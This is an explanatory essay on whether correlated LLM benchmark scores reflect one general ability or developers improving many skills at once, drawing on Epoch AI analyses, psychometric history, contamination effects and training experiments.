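Other researchers have calculated how much of the variation between models a single combined score can capture. The answer depends on which models and benchmarks they include:

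- Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts it at about half.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.
- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. On a set of four, the share was 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 and 64% for those released from September 2024, but the later group had only four models, too few to confirm a decline.

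Psychologists have argued about the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence explains why scores on different mental tests are positively correlated. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that overlapping skills could produce the pattern without any general ability. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated skills, and each test depends equally on a random 500 of them. Two tests then share about 250 skills, so their scores correlate at about 0.5.

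With AI models there is a further explanation, because developers decide what to improve. Epoch AI's post describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and have to be improved separately, but developers work on them all at once because customers want all of them.

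Progress over time can produce a strong correlation in the contingent world. Suppose models improve at both coding and history from year to year, and this shared improvement gives each set of scores a variance of 400. Differences between models within a year add a variance of 100 to each set, and these differences are unrelated across the two subjects. The correlation is then 400 ÷ (400 + 100) = 0.8 across all the years, but zero among models from the same year. Epoch AI warns that its own correlations are higher for benchmarks with results from many years. Model size can have a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes an analysis of 29 models in which the factor that explained most of the shared variation had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

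Scores on different tests can also be correlated because the tests share a format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practising multiple-choice questions improved models' scores on several tests with quite different content.

After allowing for the general score, the most important remaining pattern in Epoch AI's post was strength at working with software tools combined with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fitted it best were all Claude models, and the five that fitted it least all came from OpenAI. The pattern was only borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding. Epoch AI counts it as slight evidence for the contingent world. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same strength in most generations of Claude, although the gap in mathematics may be closing.

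Agreement between benchmarks does not protect an index from contamination. Epoch AI accepts that developers can train for particular benchmarks, so its index may overestimate some models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how such an error can stay hidden. It estimated that the price of AI services of a given quality was falling by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination hardly changed the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.998, but it moved the estimated rate by 0.49 log points. A stable ranking therefore gives little assurance about the size of a gap, which a tester needs to know when measuring how far scores fall from familiar to unfamiliar tasks.

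### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

| Test | If one general ability is responsible | If shared training targets or formats are responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Compare models of similar age and size | Scores still rise and fall together | Most of the correlation disappears |
| Ask the same questions in new formats | The ranking stays much the same | Models that had practised the old format lose their lead |
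| Use a benchmark for something developers have not trained for | Scores follow the general index | Scores follow it weakly or not at all |
| Train a model on one ability | Unrelated abilities improve too | Only that ability and close relatives improve |

In *AGC-Bench* (2026), a test of creativity, one factor explained 81.5% of the variation among 83 models across six creative domains. The researchers checked whether reasoning ability or scoring method could account for this. One factor still explained 76.8% after they removed the effect of a separate measure of reasoning, and the factor remained when they analysed benchmarks with different scoring methods separately. These results make both explanations less likely, but the factor could still reflect developers improving creative writing in all six domains together.

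Epoch AI's post suggests the third test, a benchmark for something unusual. But outsiders do not know what data models were trained on, so they cannot be sure what is unusual for a given model. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which could make abilities look more separate than they are.

Training experiments provide the most direct evidence, because the researcher controls what the model practises. The results from Tam and colleagues do not fit either explanation neatly. ReTool and SMITH started from the same model, but ReTool's gains were mostly limited to practised puzzles, while SMITH's were not. How far a skill transfers therefore seems to depend partly on how the model learned it. If so, a strong correlation across past models may not hold for the next one, and testers will have to measure that model's scores at each distance.
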